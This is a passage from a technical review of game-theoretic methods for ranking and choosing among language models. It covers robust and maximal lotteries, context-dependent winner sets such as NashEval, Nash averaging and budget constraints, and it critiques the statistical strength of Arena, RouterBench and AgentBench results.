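The case for robust lotteries depends on real differences between groups, but the smaller groups have few votes. In the Arena data, Gemini's weak results come from the two languages with the fewest votes per pair. If a model were exactly as good as each of its 22 rivals on Russian prompts, with 14 votes per pair, it would still win four votes or fewer against at least one rival in 87% of samples. That is a win rate of at most 31% after smoothing. Gemini's 28.6% win rate is only weak evidence that Russian-speaking users prefer some other model.

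#### Reversal rates

Khalaf and colleagues measure disagreement with a reversal rate, the chance that two randomly drawn groups prefer different models in a pair, where groups with more votes are more likely to come up. The five most disputed pairs have rates of 42% to 47%. These figures sound dramatic, but the rate depends only on which side each language's majority takes. If the languages on one side cast a share $s$ of the pair's votes, the rate is

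$$2s(1-s)$$

which can never exceed 50%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash against the thinking version of Opus 4, the majority of 54 English votes favours Opus. The majorities of 5 Chinese, 17 Polish and 10 Russian votes favour Gemini. Those three languages cast 37% of the votes, so the rate is 47%, and it would be the same if every majority were as narrow as possible.

In all five pairs, the Chinese, Polish and Russian majorities are each based on 5 to 30 votes. If 60% of a language's users prefer one model, a sample of five votes shows the opposite majority 32% of the time. In four of the five pairs, the English majority prefers one model and the majorities in the other three languages prefer the other. If users in every language were evenly split on every pair, this pattern would appear by chance in about one pair in eight, or 32 of the 253. The five highly disputed pairs are therefore not evidence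 of a lasting difference between languages.

#### Held-out votes

Testing on held-out votes is a better check, but when there are few of them, a mixture can look better than a single model simply because it averages over more votes. A fifth of the Chinese votes is about two votes per pair. If all 23 models were equally good, a single model would almost certainly lose 0–2 to at least one of its 22 rivals. An even lottery over four models would do that badly only if all four lost 0–2 to the same rival, which is much less likely. A fairer test would compare the robust lottery with an ordinary mixture of the same number of strong models.

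The fall in the gap from 6% to 2% also doesn't show that the robust lottery wins more votes overall. The ordinary lottery's win rate is exactly 50% on its training votes, so it was about 44% on held-out votes. The robust lottery's win rate drops less, but it starts below 50% because the lottery gives up some of its pooled win rate to help the weaker groups.

The HUMAINE results raise similar doubts. On the training votes, the lowest win rate is roughly 20% for ethnic groups but 38% for political groups. Yet Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank shifts slightly less between ethnic groups (1.3 places on average) than between political groups (1.5). Sample size is a simpler explanation for the gap in win rates, since the smallest ethnic group has about 13 votes per pair and the smallest political group has 27.

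The membership of the robust set is also uncertain. Khalaf and colleagues describe robust lotteries as a way to find a small set of complementary models. On the full Arena data, that set includes Opus 4 but not o3. When they resampled the votes, however, o3 was one of the main models to gain weight as the radius grew, and Opus 4 is not among the seven models whose average weights they plot. An evaluator should therefore publish how often each model is a robust winner across resamples, as with the ordinary winner set.

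Changing the group shares does not protect against errors in the margins themselves. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) addresses those errors by choosing a mixture for the worst case over a range of preference probabilities. In a test with eight candidate texts for each of 8,000 prompts, the method's best setting produced a mixture that beat one from a standard equilibrium method under more than 97% of moderate random perturbations. That figure measures only how often the robust mixture won, so its lead may have been small.

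#### What the theorems add

Khalaf and colleagues prove that a lottery over few models can come close to the best guarantee. To get within a margin of $\varepsilon$, a lottery over *m* models and *K* groups needs at most

$$\max\left\{\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\ln(4m),\; \frac{32\rho^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln(8mK)\right\}$$

models. The loosest setting is an $\varepsilon$ of 1, at which every lottery qualifies. Even then the bound for 23 models is 36, more than the whole field. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, or five percentage points of win rate, the bound only starts to exclude anything in fields of more than about 8,300 models. The theorem also requires a radius no larger than the smallest group's share, which is 0.07 in the Arena data. It therefore doesn't explain why the robust lottery at radius 1 has only four models.

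Another theorem limits the harm from wrong estimates of the group shares. With $n$ votes and a probability of $1-\delta$, the true shares lie within a radius of

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{K}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

and the robust lottery for that radius loses by a margin of at most $4\rho$. For the Arena data at 95% confidence, the radius is 0.024, so the lottery wins at least 45% of the votes. But the theorem treats each group's margins as exact, and those are the least certain part of the data.

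It also gives no reason to prefer the robust lottery. Replacing the estimated shares with any others within the radius changes each payoff by at most $2\rho$. An ordinary maximal lottery breaks even or better under the estimated shares, so it loses by at most $2\rho$ under the true ones. The same argument halves the bound for the robust lottery, so the two have equal guarantees.

### Choosing the radius and the groups

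A radius of 0.024 covers sampling error in the group shares, while a radius of 1 covers a population made up entirely of the smallest group. The choice of radius depends on which future users the evaluator wants to prepare for, which the votes alone don't determine. In the 51–49 example, any radius up to 0.01 leaves A as the only winner, while a radius of 0.05 gives A 60% and B 40%. An evaluator could reasonably base the radius on how much the group shares have moved in the past. Khalaf and colleagues plot the language shares of the Arena votes week by week, which is the kind of record an evaluator would need.

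At radius 1, the size of a group has no effect on the robust lottery. If 99% of users always prefer A and 1% always prefer B, the lottery is still an even split between A and B, and it wins only 25.5% of the pooled votes against A. This is reasonable if the evaluator thinks each group has an equal claim to protection, but it makes little sense when a group exists only because someone divided the data finely.

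The result depends on the choice of groups as well as the radius. Suppose the evaluator divides the same 51–49 population into city and country residents, and both groups split 51–49. A beats B in each group, so A is a robust Condorcet winner at every radius and the 49% get no protection. The method helps a minority only if the evaluator's groups separate that minority from the majority.

HUMAINE shows how easily an evaluation can miss an important division among users. Petrova and colleagues found that age divides users most, shifting a model's rank by an average of 2.8 places. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranks first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and in Britain it falls from second to tenth between the same age groups. Khalaf and colleagues tested ethnicity and politics but not age, although the data record it, and their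 15 models do not include Magistral.

#### Methods that don't need named groups

Kim and colleagues avoid having to choose the groups by sorting voters by their first choice and working out the size of each group from the pairwise votes. Voters who rank a system first prefer it to every rival, so their share can't exceed the system's lowest win rate. In the four-system example, the lowest win rates are 40% for A, 35% for B, 25% for C and 0% for D. These limits add up to 100%, and so must the true shares, so each share equals its limit. In most data, the limits leave a range of possible shares. The reasoning also assumes that every voter could rank all the systems.

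*Pluralistic Leaderboards* protects unnamed groups differently. It requires that no large group collectively prefer an excluded model to all the models near the top.

#### When the group is known at the time of use

If a service knows which group a user belongs to, it can give different groups different systems instead of the same lottery. In the 51–49 example, it could give A to the first group and B to the second, so each group would get its favourite. The even lottery wins only 25% of either group's votes against that favourite.

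Overlapping groups make this harder, because a user may belong to several groups but can receive only one lottery. Brodkey and colleagues give an algorithm that handles these overlaps and learns from one comparison per user. They prove that within any group, no single lottery beats the algorithm's result by more than a small error. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 with the algorithm and 1.28 with one lottery for everyone.

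The evaluator still has to name the groups in advance, and the service has to identify which voters belong to each one. Small groups also require more votes in total, because the error depends on the number of voters in each group. For a group with 7% of the users, the evaluator needs about 14 times as many votes in total to reach the same accuracy as for the whole population.

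## Finding separate winner sets for different prompts and tasks

A robust lottery allows for changes in who votes, but it uses the same mixture of systems for every prompt. An evaluator can also look for a separate winner set for each prompt or kind of task.

### What pooling hides

Suppose the 100 votes on each pair in the four-system example come from 100 prompts instead of 100 users: 40 about coding, 35 about writing and 25 about translation, with the same preferences as the three groups of users. A wins every vote on coding prompts, B on writing prompts and C on translation prompts. The pooled lottery, which picks A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, wins 25% of the votes against A on coding, 10% against B on writing and 15% against C on translation. A service that used each prompt type's winner would beat the pooled lottery in about 83% of votes. The lottery's guarantee still holds because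 it covers only rivals that choose a system without using the prompt.

Real benchmarks contain similar reversals. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected the results of 33 language models on 21 sets of test questions. GPT-5 solved 86% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 58%. On SWE-bench, which tests fixing problems in real software projects, Claude solved 35% and GPT-5 solved 16%. Pooling the 1,555 problems from both benchmarks puts GPT-5 ahead by 64% to 51%, which would mislead a team that mostly fixes bugs.

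*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* builds pairwise votes from results like these for ten models and 8,742 prompts, and calls the data RouterBench. If only one model succeeds, it wins. If both fail, they tie. If both succeed, a language model judges which answer is better. There are three such judges, instructed to emphasise rigour, depth or efficiency. The test scores decide 22% of the pairs, the judges decide 41%, and the remaining 37% are ties in which both models failed.

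Pooling the votes within each benchmark makes Gemini 2.5 Pro the only winner on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and GPT-5 the only winner on LiveCodeBench. The winner sets for single prompts vary widely, and some have several members. GPT-5 isn't in the set for two of the LiveCodeBench prompts that the paper shows.

The MMLU-Pro result depends heavily on the judges. GPT-5 is more accurate in Li and colleagues' data, at 87.4% against 85.7%, but the judges determine the outcome for 76% of the pairs on this exam and the scores for only 13%.

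Some of the variation between prompts is also unpredictable. A model that fails a problem can't be a winner if any other model solves it, because the successful model dominates the one that failed. GPT-5 failed about 14% of the LiveCodeBench problems, so it was bound to be left out of some winner sets. The winner set for one prompt describes how ten particular answers compared. It helps with future prompts only to the extent that features of the prompt predict which models will do well.

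### Estimating a matrix for each prompt

NashEval, the method in the same paper, replaces the single payoff matrix with one that depends on the context $x$. The context is anything the evaluator knows before choosing a system, such as the prompt's text, language and subject, or the user group. The entry $M_{ij}(x)$ is the margin of system *i* over system *j* in that context.

The votes fill in very little of this matrix directly. The roughly 136,000 votes in the Arena release that Khalaf and colleagues used cover 128,336 different opening prompts, so most prompts have one vote on one pair. NashEval therefore predicts the other margins from votes on similar prompts. It converts the prompt's text into 64 numbers that represent its content, and fits a model made of many small decision trees to predict each margin.

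The simplest approach would be to solve the game with these predictions, but any systematic error in them would then carry over to the lottery. NashEval first corrects the predictions with the votes that exist. For votes on pairs, the corrected value is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \hat M_{ij}(x) + \frac{S_{ij}}{e_{ij}(x)}\,\big(Z_{ij} - \hat M_{ij}(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat M_{ij}(x)$ is the predicted margin, and $Z_{ij}$ is the vote, which is 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. $S_{ij}$ is 1 if someone compared the pair on this prompt and 0 if not, and $e_{ij}(x)$ is the chance of such a comparison. The prediction for each prompt comes from a model trained on other prompts, so it can't copy the vote.

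Suppose the true margin on some kind of prompt is 0.40, the predicted margin is 0.10, and a fifth of these prompts get a vote on the pair. On prompts with a vote, the correction averages 0.30 divided by 0.2, or 1.5. On the other four fifths, the correction is zero. The average correction over all these prompts is therefore 0.30, which raises the estimate to the true 0.40.

The correction also works approximately when the evaluator has to estimate the chance of a comparison. If the evaluator uses 0.22 instead of 0.20 in this example, the correction still reduces the error from 0.30 to about 0.03. In general, the remaining error is the error in the prediction multiplied by the relative error in the estimated chance, so it is zero if either the prediction or the estimated chance is exactly right.

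#### Rare pairs

Dividing by a small chance gives each vote a very large weight. The next table assumes a true margin of 0.40 that the model predicts correctly, so the correction only adds noise. The last column shows how many prompts or tasks are needed to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.1.

| Data | Chance of comparing a given pair | Value after a win | Value after a loss | Prompts or tasks needed |
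|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench, 20 of 45 pairs per prompt | 44% | 1.75 | -2.75 | 189 |
| Five driving agents, one of ten pairs | 10% | 6.4 | -13.6 | 840 |
| 15 Arena models, one of 105 pairs | 1% | 63 | -147 | 8,820 |

A real margin must lie between -1 and 1, so a single corrected value is useless as an estimate. In all three rows, the evaluator needs about 84 votes on the pair, and collecting them takes more prompts when the pair is rarer.

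Uneven sampling increases the noise. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a 50% chance of a comparison and another 1,000 each have a 0.5% chance. The second group supplies about five votes, which together count as much as the 500 votes from the first. The standard error of the overall margin is then 0.21, about what 20 equally weighted votes would give. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, use the same kind of correction for overall rankings and warn that it can become unstable when some pairs are rarely compared. They suggest remedies such as capping the weights, although a cap brings back some of the bias.

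Both methods also assume that votes are missing at random, meaning that among prompts with the same context, whether a user votes doesn't depend on which answer they would favour. If users tend to leave without voting when one model gives a poor answer, the votes will make that model look better than it is, and the correction can't detect this.

The correction can still help a lot when the predictions are poor. In simulations by Frauen and colleagues with 1,000 prompts, it reduced the error in average win rates from 0.38 to 0.15. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true values in 94% of runs with the correction, compared with 17% without it. On 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the corrected and uncorrected scores were similar, but the uncorrected confidence intervals had almost no width. For a ranking based on plenty of real votes, the main benefit may therefore be a more realistic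 estimate of uncertainty.

NashEval's corrected values are so noisy that it needs to fit a second model, which predicts them from the context and averages out much of the noise across similar prompts. The correction removes most of the first model's error, but it does not reduce the second model's error.

### From matrices to lotteries

An evaluator could now solve a separate game for every prompt. NashEval instead trains a small neural network that takes a context and returns a lottery. The training minimises the gap, which is the most that an opponent could gain against the lottery $p$:

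$$G(p; x) = \max_q \left\{\, q^\top \hat M(x)\, p + \Omega(p) - \Omega(q) \,\right\}$$

Here, $\hat M(x)$ is the matrix from the second fit, and $\Omega$ is the penalty that makes the equilibrium unique. The penalty can also include each system's price. Without the penalty, the gap is the lottery's exploitability.

Suppose the network always picks A in the four-system example. The best reply is C, which beats A by 0.20, so the gap is 0.20 if we ignore the penalty. Training then shifts probability from A towards B and D, which both beat C. The best reply changes as the lottery changes, and D loses its weight again because B does better against A. The gap reaches zero when the lottery has 50% on A, 20% on B and 30% on C.

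The network trains on many prompts at once, so it never needs the solution to any single game. But the network's last step gives every system a probability above zero, so the winner set depends on a cut-off. NashEval counts a system as a winner if its probability exceeds 0.001.

In the paper, solving the estimated games directly gave similar results on simulated data with three or five voters. The solver was much slower than the network because it checked every possible group of winners, and ten systems have 1,023 such groups. Standard optimisation methods avoid this search, so an evaluator with a moderate number of prompts could solve each game directly instead of using the network.

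### Results on RouterBench

The paper used 8,242 RouterBench prompts for training, with votes on 20 random pairs per prompt from one randomly chosen judge. For the other 500 prompts, all three judges voted on all 45 pairs, which gave a complete payoff matrix for testing.

The F1 score measures how well a predicted winner set matches the one from the complete matrix. It is twice the number of systems the two sets share, divided by the sum of their sizes, so it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. The margins in the last column are each method's average result against NashEval.

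| Method | F1 | Exploitability | Margin against NashEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.300 | 0.380 | 0 |
| NashEval without the correction | 0.287 | 0.398 | -0.016 |
| Bradley-Terry for each prompt, with the correction | 0.274 | 0.395 | -0.010 |
| Bradley-Terry for each prompt, without the correction | 0.270 | 0.401 | 0.014 |
| One maximal lottery for all prompts | 0.246 | 0.423 | -0.030 |
| Top three of a pluralistic leaderboard | 0.242 | 0.470 | -0.136 |

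NashEval has the best F1 and the lowest exploitability, but the differences are small. With ties counted as half a win, it scores 51.5% against the single lottery for all prompts. The table's figure of 0.014 for uncorrected Bradley-Terry would mean that Bradley-Terry beats NashEval. But according to the paper's text, NashEval beats every competitor, so either the text or the sign in the table is wrong.

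The paper reports a spread of at most 0.003 for each of these figures, but this spread is between repeated runs on the same 500 test prompts. If the margin between two methods typically varies by 0.5 from prompt to prompt, the sampling error over 500 prompts is about 0.02. The leads of 0.010 and 0.016 could then easily disappear on a new set of prompts.

RouterBench also doesn't test the correction under realistic conditions. Every pair has the same known chance of being compared, whereas Arena shows some models more often than others and doesn't collect votes on every answer. In the paper's simulations, the chance varies with the context, but only between 25% and 75%. NashEval did better than the other methods when the simulations had three or five voters with different tastes. With one voter, whose preferences can't form a cycle, Bradley-Terry did about as well.

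### What an F1 of 0.3 means

If the predicted and true sets have the same size, an F1 of 0.3 means that 30% of the listed systems belong. An average F1 of 0.3 could also come from predicting the set exactly for 30% of prompts and getting every member wrong for the rest. Either way, someone who relied on the list for a particular prompt would usually be misled about most of its members.

A useful baseline is an uninformative evaluator that names all ten models as winners on every prompt. It scores 0.18 when there is one true winner, 0.33 when there are two, and 1 when all ten tie, as they do whenever every model fails. If all ten tied on 15% of the prompts and every other prompt had a single winner, it would average about 0.30. The paper doesn't report this baseline or the sizes of the true winner sets, so we can't tell whether NashEval does better.

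Set size also affects the comparison with Bradley-Terry, which selects one model per prompt. When the true set has three members, selecting one of them gives an F1 of only 0.5. Part of NashEval's lead in F1 may therefore come from selecting more models.

A low score isn't surprising, since it's hard to predict which model will succeed on a single prompt. Li and colleagues tested programs called routers, which send each prompt to the model they predict will do best. On prompts that at most three of 20 small models answered correctly, two of the leading routers got the right answer less than 25% of the time. The best routers did about as well overall as a rule that always uses the most accurate model for each dataset, so they had probably learned mostly to distinguish broad kinds of task, such as mathematics and programming.

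The NashEval results fit this explanation. The winner sets for single prompts are mostly wrong, but the share of prompts each model wins within a subject is close to the true share. An evaluator can trust a statement like "GPT-5 often wins on mathematics" more than the winner set for one mathematics problem.

### Results on driving agents

The second test compares five programs that drive a simulated car. The context is a road configuration, which includes the number of lanes and the traffic density. The programs were trained with different rewards for speed, staying in the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions. Three simulated judges weigh these aims differently. About a third of the true payoff matrices contain cycles.

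NashEval reaches an F1 of 0.708 here, compared with 0.525 for corrected Bradley-Terry and 0.505 for a single lottery. Assuming no exact ties, naming all five programs every time would score at most about 0.56, because the two thirds of configurations without a cycle have only one winner. NashEval scores higher than that, so its sets contain information about the context.

The correction didn't improve them. Without it, the F1 is 0.713, and the difference is well within the 0.023 spread between runs. One likely reason is that the predictions were already good. The data have 80 comparisons for each of 256 configurations, or about eight per pair, while a RouterBench prompt never has more than one training vote on a pair.

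The target is also easier to predict because the true matrix for a test configuration averages results over 64 starting situations, so it describes a kind of task instead of one attempt. However, the test covers only 32 configurations, and NashEval gets just 50.3% head to head against the single lottery.

### How much of the variation in Arena votes is noise?

The paper also looks for differences between contexts in human votes by dividing 17,480 Arena votes on 15 models by language and by whether the prompt involves code, mathematics or detailed instructions. It then computes a maximal lottery for each subgroup that has votes on at least 90% of the 105 model pairs, and treats the missing pairs as ties.

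A subgroup can meet this condition with very few votes per pair. For the charts that compare these lotteries with NashEval's predictions, the minimum is 100 votes, less than one per pair. The coverage rule is stricter in practice, because it would take about 240 randomly spread votes to reach 90% of the pairs, but that is still only 2.3 per pair. If the 15 models have the same mix of prompts as the full release, there are about 87 votes per pair for English prompts, 17 for Polish, 13 for mathematics, 11 for Russian and 9 for Chinese.

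The paper measures the distance between two lotteries by the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. The average distance is 0.61 between languages, 0.90 between prompts with and without code, and 0.50 between prompts with and without mathematics. It is zero between prompts with and without detailed instructions.

We can compare these figures with chance. If the 15 models were equally good and the margins were pure noise without exact ties, then by Brandl's theorem on random games, every odd-sized group would be equally likely to be the winner set. Two lotteries that each spread their weight evenly over one such random group would have 43% of their weight in common on average, and uneven weights would reduce the overlap. Noise alone would therefore give an average distance of at least 0.57, so the 0.61 between languages is weak evidence of real differences.

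This is an extreme case, since some of the 15 models are clearly better than others. The zero distance for detailed instructions also shows that the lotteries don't always vary at random. The difference for code is more credible than the one for languages, because the two subgroups have roughly 48 and 118 votes per pair. Even so, one reversed majority can move all the weight, so a distance of 0.90 may not reflect a large change in preferences.

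When a subgroup of prompts has few votes, chance can easily keep the best model from beating every rival. In the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro isn't a winner on prompts with mathematics but no code. Suppose a model would win 58% of votes against each of 14 rivals in the long run. With 13 votes per pair, it would beat all 14 in only about 1% of samples. In the other 99%, at least one rival would match or beat it, and the winner set could change even though the model was the best on these prompts.

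NashEval's predictions agree with the subgroup lotteries in some cases but not others. On English prompts without code, mathematics or detailed instructions, both give Gemini 2.5 Pro all the weight. On English coding prompts, NashEval picks DeepSeek R1 every time, and the subgroup lottery gives it 71%. On English prompts with detailed instructions, NashEval divides most of the weight between DeepSeek R1 and Gemini, while the subgroup lottery gives GPT-4.1 58%. NashEval learned from the same votes, so even close agreement wouldn't be independent confirmation. The paper calls the comparison descriptive because nobody knows the true winner sets.

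An evaluator could test whether the differences between subgroups are noise by randomly reassigning the votes to subgroups of the same sizes, recomputing the lotteries, and repeating this many times. If the lotteries from the shuffled subgroups usually differ as much as the real ones, the data don't support publishing separate winner sets. The paper doesn't report such a test.

Rankings for specific kinds of prompts can be uncertain. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, used the same Arena release to fit Bradley-Terry scores for ten models, with scores that varied by ten prompt labels, such as code and creative writing. They then computed a 95% confidence interval for each model's rank. Six of the ten models could rank first on prompts labelled only as mathematics, and four could on prompts labelled only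 as code.

Context does matter for some models. Grok-4 ranked first for a mixture of labels that represents creative tasks and last for one that represents complex coding, and neither interval contained any other rank. But this method estimates only nine score differences in each context, while a payoff matrix for ten models has 45 margins, so winner sets from the same votes are likely to be even less certain.

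The evidence supports using a few broad contexts rather than finding a separate winner set for every prompt. If one model gets 60% of the votes against each of 14 rivals, and the evaluator knows in advance that it is the likely winner, confirming this takes about 100 votes on each of the 14 pairs, or 1,400 votes per context. The Arena votes on the 15 models average 166 per pair, which is enough for one such test on the pooled data but not for a separate test in each language.

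## Turning the winner set into a ranking, a choice or a shortlist

A winner set doesn't order the systems, and it can have several members when a company wants only one. Its size also depends on the votes, so an evaluator who has to recommend exactly five systems can't count on the set having five members. Several methods produce a ranking, a single choice or a shortlist of fixed size, some by extending the game and others by replacing it.

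### A ranking by levels

Lanctot and colleagues produce a full ranking with a method they call iterative maximal lotteries. The evaluator solves the game, records the winners, removes them, and solves the game again for the remaining systems until none are left. Each round gives one level of the ranking, and the weights in the lottery decide the order within a level. If we count levels from the bottom, a system on level $\ell$ with a weight of $p_i$ scores

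$$\ell - 1 + p_i$$

In the four-system example, the first round removes A, B and C, which leaves D for the second. A scores 1.5, C 1.3, B 1.2 and D 1.0. The decimals are misleading, because C ranks above B only because of its larger weight in the lottery, even though B beats C 75–25. Publishing the members of a level as tied would be better.

A system can also lose to one on a lower level, as C does to D. This can't happen when a system is alone on its level, because it is the Condorcet winner among the remaining systems, so it beats everything below it.

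Lanctot and colleagues applied the method to AgentBench, with 25 language models as the candidates and eight tasks as the voters. It produced 17 levels. GPT-4 came first with a score of 17, followed by Claude, GPT-3.5-turbo, text-davinci-003, Claude Instant and text-davinci-002, each alone on its level. Chatglm and t-bison-001 shared the next level, possibly because they tied.

The levels can show differences that are hard to see in an average. On AgentBench's own overall score, text-davinci-002 and t-bison-001 are only 0.07 apart, but text-davinci-002 beats t-bison-001 on more tasks than it loses. With eight tasks, though, a 5–3 result is enough for a win and one changed result would make it a tie, so a difference of one level can depend on a single task.

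Adding a new system can also reorder the existing ones. In the four-system example, adding X pushes C out of the winner set. The next round compares only C and D, and D wins. C falls from joint first to last place, even though its results against A, B and D haven't changed.

There is little evidence on whether such rankings predict future results. Lanctot and colleagues ranked Diplomacy players from 28,049 games and counted how many pairs finished in the opposite order in 3,000 other games, repeating this for 50 random splits. The Copeland rule, which ranks players by how many opponents they beat, made the fewest errors and did significantly better than Elo. Copeland was the only method tested that always puts a Condorcet winner first. Iterative maximal lotteries, which also do this, were not included, so we can't judge from this test how well they would predict.

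### Scoring systems against the equilibrium

Nash averaging, the method of Balduzzi and colleagues, solves the game only once. It scores each system by its average payoff against the equilibrium lottery:

$$s_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\, p_j$$

Every winner ties with the lottery and scores 0. If the lottery gives weight to all the winners, every other system scores below 0. In the four-system example, with margins as payoffs, A, B and C score 0 and D scores -0.20. The scores measure how far each losing system is from being competitive but don't order the winners.

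The two methods can disagree about the losers. Suppose X has joined and D draws with it. The new lottery gives A 2/9, B 4/9 and X 3/9. C scores -0.14 against this lottery and D scores -0.51, mostly because D loses every vote to B. Nash averaging therefore puts C above D, while the ranking by levels does the opposite. Nash averaging compares the losers only with the winners, so the ranking by levels suits someone who needs a replacement if all the winners become unavailable.

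When there is a Condorcet winner, Nash averaging ranks every other system only by its result against that winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only winner in the pooled Arena votes of Khalaf and colleagues, so the order of the other 22 models would depend only on their votes against Gemini. With about 147 votes per pair, each model's win rate against Gemini has a standard error of about four percentage points. Bradley-Terry scores use each model's votes against all its opponents, so they give a steadier order for the models below Gemini.

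Balduzzi and colleagues want an evaluation method to be robust to small changes in the data, but such changes can make the scores jump. If C beats A 51–49 in the four-system example, B is a winner and scores 0. If two voters switch and A beats C 51–49, A is the only winner and B scores -0.30, even though none of B's own results changed.

The scores of losing systems can also depend on which equilibrium the evaluator uses. In the earlier example, where X ties with Y and Z, and Y beats Z 60–40, Z scores 0 if the equilibrium is X alone and -0.20 if it is Y alone. Balduzzi and colleagues use the most even equilibrium, which gives Z -0.10. But adding a copy of X shifts that equilibrium towards X and raises Z's score to -0.07.

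#### When the opponent picks a task

Balduzzi and colleagues also ran the version in which the opponent picks an Atari game. They found that human players tied with the best programs of the time, and concluded that programs had not yet surpassed humans. The equilibrium concentrates on games that are hard for the programs, so averages over all the games can suggest that the programs were ahead.

On AgentBench, this version puts 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, 13.5% on household tasks, and none on the other six tasks. Web shopping is the only task on which GPT-4 isn't first. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo therefore tie at 0.889, although GPT-4 beats every other model when each task has one vote. The result is useful to someone worried about the worst mix of tasks, but it poorly summarizes how the models do on all eight.

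### Ratings with prompts as players

Liu, Gemp and colleagues add prompts to a game between models without making the prompt player an opponent of every model. Their game has three players:

- The king picks a model, and gains when a judge prefers its answer to the rebel's.
- The rebel also picks a model, and gains when the king loses. If both pick the same model, the rebel receives -1.
- The prompt player picks a prompt, and gains more when the judge's preference is stronger, whichever model it favours.

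A model's rating is how much the king's payoff would change if the king always picked that model while the other players kept their equilibrium strategies. At an exact equilibrium, no rating is above zero, and every model the king picks with positive probability has a rating of zero. The prompt player rarely picks prompts that strong models answer equally well, so those prompts have little effect on the ratings.

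This game isn't zero-sum, so it can have many equilibria with different payoffs. Liu and colleagues start with an even mixture for each player and a penalty for departing from it. They gradually lower the penalty and follow the solution until it reaches an equilibrium. To keep copies of an option from skewing this process, they measure how similar two options are by comparing their payoffs. If a player has one option A and ten copies of option B, an ordinary even mixture gives the copies of B 91% of the weight in total, while theirs gives A and B half each.

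Before Liu and colleagues added any copies in their experiment with copied prompts, most models had the same rank in the equilibrium ranking as under Elo, and a few differed by one or two places. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first. Under another kind of equilibrium, which lets the players coordinate their choices, it tied for first with GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. Comparisons with models from their own families raised the ratings of all three the most, while comparisons with Llama and Mistral models lowered them. Liu and colleagues warn that Gemini 1.5 Pro's first place is weak evidence of its quality, because it was also the judge.

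They also simulated how developers might respond to each rating. Each simulated model has a level in each of several skills, each prompt tests some mixture of the skills, and each new model is built to get the highest rating. Under Elo, new models specialised in whichever skill the initial prompts tested most. Under the equilibrium ratings, new models improved in different skills over time. This is a plausible advantage, although real skills are unlikely to be as independent as the simulated ones.

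The method needs far more data than an arena collects. Every pair of models has to answer every prompt, so 17 models and 500 prompts require 68,000 comparisons. Liu and colleagues asked for eight judgements on each comparison, or 544,000 in all. In practice, collecting that many judgements requires a language model as the judge.

### Choosing one system to deploy

A company that wants one system can use the winner set as a filter and choose among its members by another criterion, such as price. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* suggests this for decisions that need a single winner. However, a member of the winner set can still lose heavily to other systems. If C is the cheapest winner in the four-system example, the company would choose it even though it loses 75–25 to both B and D.

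The filter can also exclude a good bargain. In the earlier example where X beats Y 501–499, Y isn't a winner, but most companies would take it at a tenth of the price. A better rule is to choose the cheapest system whose worst defeat is within a limit the company sets. With a limit of 60–40, only A qualifies among the four systems, and Y qualifies in the other example.

A company that splits traffic by the weights keeps the guarantee of at least half the votes against any rival. It pays the weighted average of the prices, has to maintain every system in the mixture, and may give the same user answers in different styles. Splitting therefore suits services that handle many independent requests better than ones where users expect a consistent assistant.

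### Adding a cost limit

If the mixture is too expensive, the evaluator can add a budget to the linear program. With a price $c_i$ for each system and a budget of $b$, the extra constraint is

$$\sum_i c_i\, p_i \leq b$$

The program then finds the best lottery that the company can afford. The opponent has no budget limit, so the lottery may win less than half the votes. Suppose 1,000 requests cost \$10 with A and \$2 with each of the other three systems. The ordinary lottery costs \$6, and smaller budgets give the following results.

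| Budget per 1,000 requests | A | B | C | Lowest win rate against any rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$6 or more | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50.0% |
| \$4 | 25% | 45% | 30% | 46.3% |
| \$2 | 0% | 70% | 30% | 42.5% |

Cutting the cost by two thirds lowers the guarantee by only 7.5 percentage points. Always using B costs the same \$2, but B wins only 35% of the time against A.

Khalaf and colleagues note that the program accepts any other linear constraint, such as a maximum average response time or a minimum average benchmark score. These limits apply to the mixture as a whole, so a very slow system can still get a small share of the requests. If no request may take that long, the evaluator has to remove the system before solving the game.

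#### A price in the payoff

NashEval, the method in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, makes both players pay for the systems they pick. Without its other penalty, this is the same as replacing each margin by

$$M_{ij} - \beta\,(c_i - c_j)$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of price. The cheaper system in each pair gets a head start, and the payoff matrix is still skew-symmetric.

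This gives the evaluator less control over spending than a budget does. If we scale the prices so that A costs 1 and the others cost 0, A's margin over B falls by $\beta$ and C's margin over A rises by $\beta$. These changes cancel out in the three-way cycle formula for A's weight, so it stays at 50% for every $\beta$ below 0.30. Above 0.30, B beats every other system and gets all the traffic. The average cost drops from \$6 to \$2, and the evaluator can't reach \$4 by raising $\beta$. NashEval's other penalty smooths this drop slightly. Averaging over many prompts smooths it further, because the drop comes at a different $\beta$ for each prompt.

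#### What the two studies found

Khalaf and colleagues solved the program for a range of budgets on the Arena votes, using prices per million input tokens. At every budget they tried, the lowest win rate across the four prompt languages was higher for robust lotteries than for ordinary maximal lotteries. This must happen when both are evaluated on the same votes, because the robust program maximises that lowest win rate.

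At their listed prices, the extra protection adds about \$0.40 per million input tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary winner, costs \$1.25, and the four-model robust lottery costs about \$1.65 on average. Opus 4 accounts for \$1.05 of that average, although it gets only 7% of the requests, so a company with a tight budget should first check how much of the guarantee it would lose without Opus 4. The prices leave out output tokens, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

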